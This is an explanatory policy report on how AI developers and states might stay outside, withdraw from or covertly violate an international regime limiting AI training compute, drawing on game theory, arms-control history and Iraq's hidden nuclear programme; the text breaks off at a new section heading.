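# How developers of AI systems might evade or exit a shared oversight regime

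## What a shared oversight regime is, and three ways out of it

A shared oversight regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules on AI development that several developers or states accept together, with some means of checking whether they comply. No such regime yet limits AI development internationally, though researchers have drafted proposals for one. The purpose is to address a problem of competition. A company or government may believe that the most capable AI systems are dangerous and build them anyway, because it expects its rivals to do so if it stops. A shared rule would let all of them be careful at once, but each would be tempted to break it, since a developer that ignores the rule while the others obey it gains ground on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been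 formally peer reviewed, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work at all unless they can trust that other states are doing the same.

Suppose that twenty states agree that developers on their territory must declare every training run that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training is the stage at which computers adjust the billions of internal numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. The duty to declare is the regime's rule. A declaration is a developer's report of a run to the overseers, and any run, site or chip that the developer hides from them is undeclared. Verification means gathering evidence on whether members comply. Enforcement is whatever the other members do to stop or punish a violation they have found.

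Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. The first is checking what developers declare, such as whether a given run produced a given model and whether the model got the reported test results. The second is establishing that nothing undeclared is going on, either inside known data centres or at hidden ones. An honest developer can help with the first job by opening its records, but no record can prove the absence of a secret site, so the second job depends on searching. A member may also refuse to let inspectors look. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation other states may presume that a country which will not cooperate has something to hide.

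### Compute, and why most proposals watch chips

Compute is the processing power that goes into training and running AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and legal thresholds usually refer to the total number of FLOP in a training run. Because chips differ in speed, proposals often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same compute. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, though a real training run gets perhaps half of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would reach the 10^25 FLOP of the invented rule in a little over three weeks, while a hundred would need more than six years.

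This arithmetic is the main reason for watching hardware. An algorithm or a finished model is a file that a person can carry out of a building unnoticed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. These chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so overseers could track new ones from the point of production.

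A FLOP threshold is still a rough measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of operations each year, so a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable models. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that overseers might verify perfectly that a model stayed under some number of operations without learning whether that number was the right one. A developer that stops its run just short of 10^25 FLOP has complied with the invented rule, whatever its model can do, so this is a failure by the people who wrote the rule rather than a case of evasion.

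### Staying outside, leaving, and cheating

Take three developers that all want to train a model at 10^26 FLOP without declaring it. Call them Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Alder works in a country that never signed, so both it and its government are outsiders. Alder breaks no promise and has no need to hide the run, but the overseers have no right to enter its data centre. How much an outsider matters depends on how far behind it is. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without imposing the pause on anyone else, they estimate that the next closest developer would need a couple of years. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that it matters a good deal which countries join, even if no member cheats.

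Birch's home country did sign, but its government then announces that it is leaving, and Birch starts the run openly. This is withdrawal, which may or may not be lawful (many treaties let a member leave after giving notice). The remaining members at least know what has happened. Their options depend on the breakout time, the interval between leaving, or starting a violation, and gaining the forbidden capability. If Birch needs two years to build a data centre, the others have that long to negotiate, threaten or catch up, but they may have only weeks if the chips are already running.

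Cedar's country signed and stays in the regime, and Cedar keeps declaring its ordinary runs, but it carries out the large run at a site the overseers do not know about. This is a covert violation, and the hidden work is a covert project. Cedar needs chips that are not in the overseers' records. It can get them by covert procurement, which means buying controlled goods while hiding the true buyer or use, or by diversion, which means moving goods from a permitted buyer or place to a forbidden one. If another member becomes suspicious, it may ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to the suspect site whether or not anyone has declared it.

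Countries can also combine these routes. A government might wait to withdraw until its developers have prepared in secret for a year and the breakout time has shrunk to almost nothing. A member could supply an outsider with chips. When judging a regime, it therefore helps to consider how difficult and risky each route would be at each moment, since a country that finds one blocked may turn to another.

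Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the training. Each member state therefore has to pass laws that control the firms on its territory, and the regime works only as well as those laws. Alder and Birch, as companies, are not parties to the treaty. A firm that dislikes the rule can lobby its government to stay out or leave, or it can move to a country that has done so. If Cedar is deceiving its own government, the police, the tax office and the electricity company could all help the inspectors. If the government ordered the run, the same institutions may be helping to hide it. Baker and colleagues aim for verification that works even in this harder case, against a state determined to conceal what it is doing.

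### What exists in December 2026

Some binding laws already resemble the invented rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the Commission can demand documents, test the model and impose fines. California has required developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents since January 2026, with further duties for the largest firms, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws include reporting duties and penalties but no system for tracking chips or finding hidden data centres, so detecting Cedar's undeclared run would depend heavily on what Cedar chooses to report. A company can also avoid the European law by keeping its model off the European market, an exit that a treaty would not offer.

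Voluntary accords cover more companies but do not bind them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks and to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. A signatory can leave by breaking its promises. Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading companies had fallen short of their safety pledges by 2024.

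Export controls are enforceable, but the country they target has not agreed to them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department extended the controls to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news aggregator's summary and so a weak source, reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. On 15 November the State Department had announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains by the United States and nine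 partners, who undertook to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reported. Singapore is one of the nine, so if the aggregator is right, it became a partner and a destination requiring licences within two days. China never accepted these measures, and its commerce ministry was still objecting on 1 December, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. A Chinese firm that obtains forbidden chips is therefore evading another country's law rather than breaking a promise made by its own government, though the practical work of hiding chips may look much the same.

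Any serious regime would need both the United States and China, which have begun talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue in September 2026. Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both official texts, which match almost word for word except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. Neither text limits what anyone may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Donald Trump as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". It also quotes him as saying "I'm not looking to open it up" about sharing technology with China, a policy that would make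 inspections difficult.

VOA, citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the incident channel was not yet operational and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met again three days later, in Shenzhen, and the accounts of that meeting do not mention the channel opening. According to the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both sides to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military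 AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Shenzhen understanding is at most a rule, reported by one side, and it lacks the other three parts of a regime. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place.

### Two detailed proposals

Two documents describe at length what a stricter regime might look like. Both proposals are intended to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

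A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Members would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The coalition could respond to countries that resist with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary by disrupting their AI projects.

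These limits are severe enough that two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used four to five times the training compute at which the draft's prohibition would begin. The chip limit fits the training limits reasonably well. By the same rough arithmetic, someone with a single cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach the level at which monitoring begins and approval is required, and about four years to reach the prohibited level.

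In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a future that the group recommends but does not claim to predict. In the scenario, intervention by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers discussing the announcement describe a treaty that lets the world's total compute keep growing, slows algorithmic progress and makes research ideas public.

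That discussion also contains the main objection to any plan that relies on counting chips. One critic expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI, after which limits on giant data centres would protect nobody. He would therefore restrict the spread of research findings, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons. Another participant thinks such a discovery is unlikely because, he says, about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, though he gives no source for the figure. A third asks what would happen if the critic had his way and only the American and Chinese governments held such an algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and the treaty would survive only if both feared the technology enough to hold back on their own. To address the same danger, the MIRI draft would restrict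 research as well as hardware, but research leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre does.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No government has put either plan into practice, so what people know about evasion comes from related evidence. Game theory can show when cheating or leaving would benefit a party, given assumptions about what each side wants. The history of arms control and environmental regulation includes real governments and companies that cheated, left or stayed out, but it omits violations that nobody discovered. AI chip smuggling involves the goods that a future cheat would need, although the smugglers have been evading export controls and have not faced inspections where the chips end up. The conduct of AI companies under current laws and pledges is evidence about the companies a regime would cover, but it comes from a time when penalties are small.

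The remaining evidence is about the future and rests on estimates. Engineers have assessed how well various methods would detect hidden or misreported AI work. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, but that the methods relying on chips and monitoring devices will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. Other researchers have modeled covert projects to estimate how many chips a state might hide, for how long, and what it could train with them. No covert AI project has been observed, so these estimates can't be checked against a real case, and their accuracy depends on the guesses used to make them.

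## Theory: when cheating, leaving or staying out pays

Cedar, the developer that stays in the regime while training a large model in secret, is making a bet. If nobody finds the hidden run, Cedar and the government behind it gain something worth G, which might be profit, military strength or a lead over rivals. If the overseers find the run in time, the gain disappears and the other members impose a loss worth L, perhaps through sanctions. Call the probability of detection p. Compared with obeying the rule, the bet is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is positive whenever

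p < G / (G + L).

A member that cares only about its average return will therefore cheat if it believes p is below this threshold. If G is 10 and L is 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, so overseers who would catch one violation in three can deter Cedar. If G rises to 100 and L stays at 30, the threshold rises to 100/130, or about 77%, and the same overseers deter nobody. The members would have to raise L to 300 to bring the threshold back to 25%.

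Believing that an AI lead would be decisive raises G. If a government expects rivals to copy any new model within months, being first is worth some sales and prestige. If it expects the first superintelligence to do research so quickly that nobody else ever catches up, being first may be worth more than all the trade it could lose to sanctions. The same belief makes joining less attractive. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, argues that the United States and China might both accept monitoring of large training runs while neither is sure that a temporary lead would last. A country that expects its lead to last has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

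The loss deters cheating only to the extent that the cheat expects to suffer it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, contends that Washington is typically reluctant to publicise violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If Cedar's government expects only an even chance of punishment after discovery, an L of 30 falls to 15 and the two thresholds rise to 40% and 87%. Even these thresholds assume that discovery ends the project. If the other members find the run and do nothing, Cedar avoids the loss and keeps the gain.

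### Detection over several years

The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely the overseers are to find it. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, and the years are independent, it has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of staying hidden for ten years. The cumulative chance of detection passes the 25% threshold for the small prize in the second year and the 77% threshold for the large prize in the seventh. Cedar might therefore rationally attempt a six-year project for the large prize, but would have to finish within a year for the small one.

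Treating each year's search as independent tends to overstate the chance of finding a hidden site, because whatever hides a site in one year will often hide it in the next. Suppose half of all hidden sites each have a 40% chance of being found each year, and the other half are never found. The chance of finding a random site is still 20% in the first year, but only about 50% over ten years. Ten more years of the same searches would barely raise that figure, but a new search method might raise it more.

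Overseers could also raise p by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then make more false accusations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

To stop a cheat, the other members must detect the violation and respond within the breakout time, which is how long the cheat needs to finish. If Cedar needs twelve months, and the others take five to notice the run and four to agree on a response and carry it out, they have three months to spare. If Cedar needs only six months, it finishes before they can carry out their response, even though they were certain to detect the run. An announced withdrawal like Birch's reduces the detection time to zero, but the others still have to respond before Birch finishes.

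The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 met this condition fairly well. Coe and Vaynman explain that large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report a new one long before it sailed. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite historians who found that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20% and that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. The two accounts can both be true if spies could count ships but not measure their size. An AI regime may face a similar difficulty, since a large data centre is easier to see than the size of the training run inside it.

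### Inspections that reassure and expose

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to better monitoring if it deters cheating. Arming is expensive, and a state can prove that it is not arming by letting inspectors in, so rivals should be able to agree on limits and share the savings.

Their model gives a fuller version of the cheating condition. One state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each short period, the secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success raises the cheat's position from V, its value after being caught and punished, to W. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is the surplus that the two sides create by avoiding arms and conflict, and thus the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. A deal without inspections can hold only if

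δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k,

where δ, slightly below one, discounts the future. The left side is the reward that the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is the temptation.

If we ignore δ and use the invented values S = 30, k = 1, λ = 10% and W − V = 100, the watching state needs a 22% chance of detection in each period. If the prize, W − V, is 300, it needs 96%. If the prize stays at 100 but the effort is twice as likely to succeed in each period, it needs 54%. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret bombs matter more when nobody else has any. By the same reasoning, a hidden cluster of chips would be worth more under a very strict AI treaty than under one that let every member keep powerful systems.

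The model assumes that successful cheating becomes known at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. A government with a much better AI system might prefer to keep it secret and use it for research or espionage. It would then also keep the reward for compliance, so the temptation to cheat would be greater than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Members could raise τ until no state would gain by cheating. Even a state that responds slowly would be no worse off than without a deal, because it would see any violation immediately and respond no more slowly than it otherwise would have. This result holds only if the watching state keeps its ability to respond. A country that had shut down its own clusters under an AI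 treaty might end up further behind than if it had never signed.

Inspections reveal more than whether the inspected side is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating but low enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns.

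They trace the problem through three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the office that protected Saddam Hussein, which had also hidden weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, but the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam and could have used what the inspectors saw. During the Cold War, both superpowers balked at an American proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites. They reached the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 after negotiators devised narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

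The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off is probably important. How often it was decisive is less clear, because Coe and Vaynman already knew which negotiations had failed when they judged its severity from officials' statements. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may also cite secrecy because it is a respectable objection. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), looks at domestic politics and, according to a New Books Network summary, finds that uncertainty over leadership changes or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

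### Where AI data centres fall

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work *War on the Rocks* applies to AI, rate technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much an inspector learns by accident. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise. Biotechnology does badly on both scales, since a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Nuclear power lies between them. Its fuel plants can serve a weapons programme, but they are separate from most other industry, and many governments have let inspectors into them.

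War on the Rocks places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large training cluster draws a lot of power, so overseers have a fair chance of finding it. They would still not know what it was being used for, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector may ask about the chips, their connections, the network traffic and the work itself. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. AI data centres therefore do quite well on visibility but badly on integration, while a finished model does badly on both because it is only a file.

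Coe and Vaynman identify three things that ease the trade-off. A neutral body can inspect a state and report only whether it complied, if both sides trust that body and neither can infiltrate it. Better sensors can monitor compliance from a distance, as satellites did for the missile limits of the 1970s. Open societies are easier to observe without special access. Most American data centres belong to private companies in a country with a free press, which makes them easier to observe, although some do secret government work. An open country may still feel that it gains less from mutual openness than a closed one does, or that the closed one has more to hide.

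Better technology can only partly help inspectors see more while intruding less, according to War on the Rocks, because software that can detect a forbidden run in a stream of reports can also extract other secrets from it. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and breakdown records might show how reliable a country's computing base is, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. A government must also consider what future AI could infer from data its rival has stored. If it limits the data it shares for that reason, some doubt about compliance remains, and opponents of the agreement at home can use it to demand more intrusive checks.

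A better detector can thus raise p but also make membership more burdensome. War on the Rocks proposes technical ways to verify compliance without revealing anything else, such as chips that can prove how much work they did without disclosing the work. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would withstand a determined state. It also assumes that both countries want some monitoring. Past negotiators have failed to settle smaller disagreements. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

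### Free-riding and undemanding rules

Alder's country never signed, and the restraint of the countries that did may make staying out attractive. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back loses 4 units but gives every country, itself included, 1 unit of safety. If all ten hold back, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. A country that stays out while the other nine hold back gets 9. If every country reasons this way, none holds back and each gets 0.

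A smaller group may survive. With five members, each gets 5 − 4 = 1 unit. If one left, the remaining four would only break even and might give up, so each of the five has a reason to stay. A sixth country has no reason to join, since it gets 5 units outside but would get only 2 inside.

The strictness of the rule also affects who joins, because a stricter rule demands more of members. Drafters may have to choose between a strict agreement with few members and a mild one with many, a trade-off that the economist Scott Barrett has analysed in environmental treaties. For pollution, the choice depends partly on the total cut, and three countries that each cut ten tonnes achieve more than ten that each cut two. Restraint on dangerous AI does not add up in the same way, because one outsider with enough chips could build the system that all the members had agreed not to build. The outsider also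 gains ground while the members hold back, whereas a country that keeps polluting may not. A strict AI treaty with few members would therefore need some way to penalise countries that stay out, such as the export controls and sanctions in the MIRI draft.

A high rate of compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little that its members would not have done anyway. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom negotiate rules that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra whose district cuts rehearsals may still make few mistakes, but only because it has switched to easier music. They call the size of the change that a treaty requires its depth.

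In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. To sustain a cut of 5%, each has to threaten a punishment that lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the general result is that a more demanding treaty needs a heavier punishment if its members would each gain by cheating.

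Downs and colleagues were answering a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or social and economic change, and saw clarification, assistance and openness as the best remedies. Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply but reject the conclusion the group drew from this. They note that the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, and cite Barrett's judgment that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals may have achieved little more than countries would have done without it. By contrast, as world trade rules became more demanding, governments made the penalties for breaking them more automatic.

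The INF Treaty seems to count against this argument, because it eliminated a whole class of missiles without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the treaty may have required less of the Soviet Union than it appeared to. This is plausible, but the same reply could explain away almost any demanding treaty that worked without punishment. Their warning against inferring too much from compliance rates is stronger. If every AI company filed legally required reports, that would be weak evidence that they would obey a cap on their most valuable product.

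### Why a way out can bring members in

Helfer (2005) observes in *Exiting Treaties* that clauses allowing withdrawal are common in arms control, trade, environmental and human rights agreements. A state can usually withdraw under these clauses without the others' consent, but this ends only its future obligations, so a government that cheated for a year and then withdrew would still be answerable for that year's violations.

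A clause that lets states leave a treaty works like insurance. Suppose a government thinks an AI treaty has an 80% chance of gaining it 10 units and a 20% chance of losing it 60. On average it would lose 4 units by joining, so it stays out. If it could leave early enough to limit the loss to 10, it would gain 6 on average by joining. The uncertainty about AI is so great that many governments might want this protection. Helfer adds that a state that leaves openly shows more respect for the rules than one that secretly evades them, and that governments sometimes threaten to leave to gain influence over an organisation.

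A withdrawal clause can also defeat the purpose of the treaty. If leaving has few consequences, a member will leave whenever the rules begin to constrain it. The political scientist Averell Schmidt used a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that withdrawal reduces the number of agreements that the other members ratify with the departing state by 7.9% over the next seven years. That is a real loss, but it would hardly restrain a government that expected a decisive lead. The figure is also an average, and countries might react differently to a withdrawal that frightened them. A notice period gives the remaining members more protection, provided that it is longer than the time they need to respond and that the departing state does not begin the forbidden work before it ends.

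### Whether fear removes the motive

The condition p < G/(G + L) assumes that each side wants to cheat. Some participants in the debate over strict AI treaties think this assumption is a mistake. They argue that the United States and China would accept such a treaty only if both were afraid of AI, and that a government that is really afraid of AI would not build it in secret. Others reply that each side would still gain from being somewhat ahead. If both were more afraid, they would agree on a lower cap, and each would then be tempted to exceed it.

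A small example shows what the reply depends on. Suppose that one more step in AI capability brings the country that takes it 6 units of ordinary benefit and imposes 3 units of danger on each of two countries. Together the countries break even, so a treaty written for their common good would set its cap at about this point. A country that takes the step alone also gains 4 units of advantage at the other's expense, so cheating brings it 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. If both countries come to think that AI is twice as dangerous, they will lower the cap to a point where the next step brings 12 units of benefit to the country that takes it and 6 units of danger to each. Cheating now brings 12 + 4 − 6 = 10, so the greater fear that led to a stricter treaty has also made cheating more tempting.

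This works because the danger grows gradually and the cheater bears only its own share. If the next step might kill everyone, the cheater's share could be 50 or 5,000 units, and it would hold back without any inspectors. So both sides of the dispute can be right, but about different treaties. A cap just below a known catastrophic threshold might need little enforcement, but a cautious treaty would leave a margin below the threshold, and cheating within that margin would be fairly safe and still benefit the cheater. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the government most confident in its own engineers would have the strongest motive to go further.

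Fearing AI also doesn't by itself make governments fear each other less, so even two governments that would both rather stop need verification. Some people add that governments occasionally keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. If so, governments have another reason not to cheat, though overseers would be unwise to rely on it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it, and that each has to weigh the shared benefits against its wish for the best possible position.

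Models of this kind cannot supply real values for G, L and p. G is the value of a lead in a technology that does not yet exist, and L depends on what other governments would decide to do after discovering a violation. Past cases give only a poor estimate of p because they leave out undiscovered violations. Deterrence also depends on a government's own private estimates of all three, which the overseers cannot see. If L is 30, a system that catches half of all violations will seem more than adequate to someone who puts G at 10, but too weak to deter cheating to someone who puts it at 100.

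## Secret violations by members: Iraq, the Soviet Union, the Khan network and Volkswagen

The cheating condition uses a single number, p, for the chance of detection. But overseers may be very likely to catch one kind of violation and very unlikely to catch another, and a member that wants to cheat can choose the second kind. Iraq did this in the 1980s, when it built much of a nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting its main nuclear research site.

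### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise by tracking uranium and plutonium, because getting enough of the right kind is the hardest step in making a bomb. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to count and sample it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier work by the RAND paper's lead author, reports that the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The system covered almost none of the material that a country had not declared.

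*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who later uncovered the programme, estimates that it cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraqi officials told them that Iraq decided on the programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. From 1982, Iraq worked on several methods of enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a machine fires charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so they land apart from the heavier ones. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and run into serious problems. Western experts did not expect anyone to choose it again, and export controls did not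 cover the parts. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for its magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home.

Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors were checking two declared reactors. They measured the declared material but did not search the other buildings. The agency had the right to call for a special inspection but had never used it, and Davis and Kay found no record that any member of the treaty had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Iraq did cheat with a declared reactor, but it obtained only five or six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of the eight kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. Iraq planned its serious production for two undeclared sites, Tarmiya, north of Baghdad,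 and a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, after which the UN Security Council ordered it, in April 1991, to declare its weapons programmes and admit inspectors almost without restriction. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of IAEA reports, Iraq's first declaration listed only nuclear material that the IAEA already knew about. It named 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the enrichment plants and the site where Iraq was designing a bomb. While the first inspection team was in Iraq, a man fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge separation project. His account helped the inspectors understand what they had seen at Tarmiya.

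On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound at Fallujah. Guards stopped them at the gate, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove round the compound and photographed uranium enrichment equipment on the trucks while Iraqi security men fired at them. Nine days later Iraq sent a letter admitting that it had been enriching uranium, but the letter, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes, still described a "peaceful nuclear programme". Iraq admitted to weapons research only in October, after another team had found the project's records in Baghdad and spent four days under siege in a car park with the documents.

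Iraq had kept the programme hidden for about a decade. Davis and Kay's article estimated that it was 18–30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but the estimate is uncertain. Only 8 of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya were running when the bombing began. Iraq had been installing about one a month since January 1990, and at that pace it would not have filled the hall until late 1995. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* also puts large-scale production in the mid-1990s.

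Even inspectors with the right to go anywhere did not learn everything quickly. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq then handed over many documents on its centrifuge and bomb-design work, apparently to pre-empt what he might reveal. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, an account by the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, rightly maintains that inspectors had already uncovered most of the programme. To do so, they had needed powers that few governments would grant. Kelley (2023), in a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, stresses that none of the weapons inspections in Iraq, Libya and South Africa was a normal inspection in the legal sense.

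The discovery also changed the ordinary system. The IAEA began to use powers it had always had, such as environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activity, including centrifuge manufacture, and lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice. Baute argues that with these powers the agency would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is persuasive for Tuwaitha but less so for Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have had to suspect the site. Baker concludes that the IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find such places. The protocol also binds only states that accept it, and many have not.

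### A programme that no longer existed

Twelve years later, governments made the opposite mistake. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before an American and British bombing campaign, and stayed away for almost four years. Before leaving, they had destroyed the known equipment and removed all the known weapon-usable material. In their last reports, they found no sign that Iraq could still produce such material in useful amounts. According to FAS's summary, they also warned that "no indication" of a programme did not prove its absence, and that it was prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and important components.

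During the gap, governments had to rely on satellite pictures, reports of attempted purchases and defectors' stories. Baute thinks that all three misled them. Pictures could not show what was happening inside a building, and defectors could invent stories that nobody could check. Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that they needed more time to finish. The invasion began that month. As an IAEA official, Baute had an interest in defending the inspections, but the American-led group that searched Iraq afterwards found nothing to contradict them. Its first leader, David Kay, who had helped to expose the real programme in 1991, said that everyone, himself included, had been wrong in their pre-war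 estimates.

Iraq's earlier deceptions help to explain the error. In 1991 it secretly destroyed equipment and documents, which left it with poor evidence when it later claimed, truthfully, to have nothing left. Past lies also make other governments more suspicious before an inspection begins, and a clean inspection can only reduce that suspicion so far. If officials are 80% sure that a country has a secret programme, and inspectors would find such a programme 80% of the time, an inspection that finds nothing should still leave the officials 44% sure. Officials who started at 20% would end at about 5%. An AI regime that had once caught a member with a hidden data centre would have the same difficulty deciding when to believe that member again.

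### The Soviet Union and a treaty without inspectors

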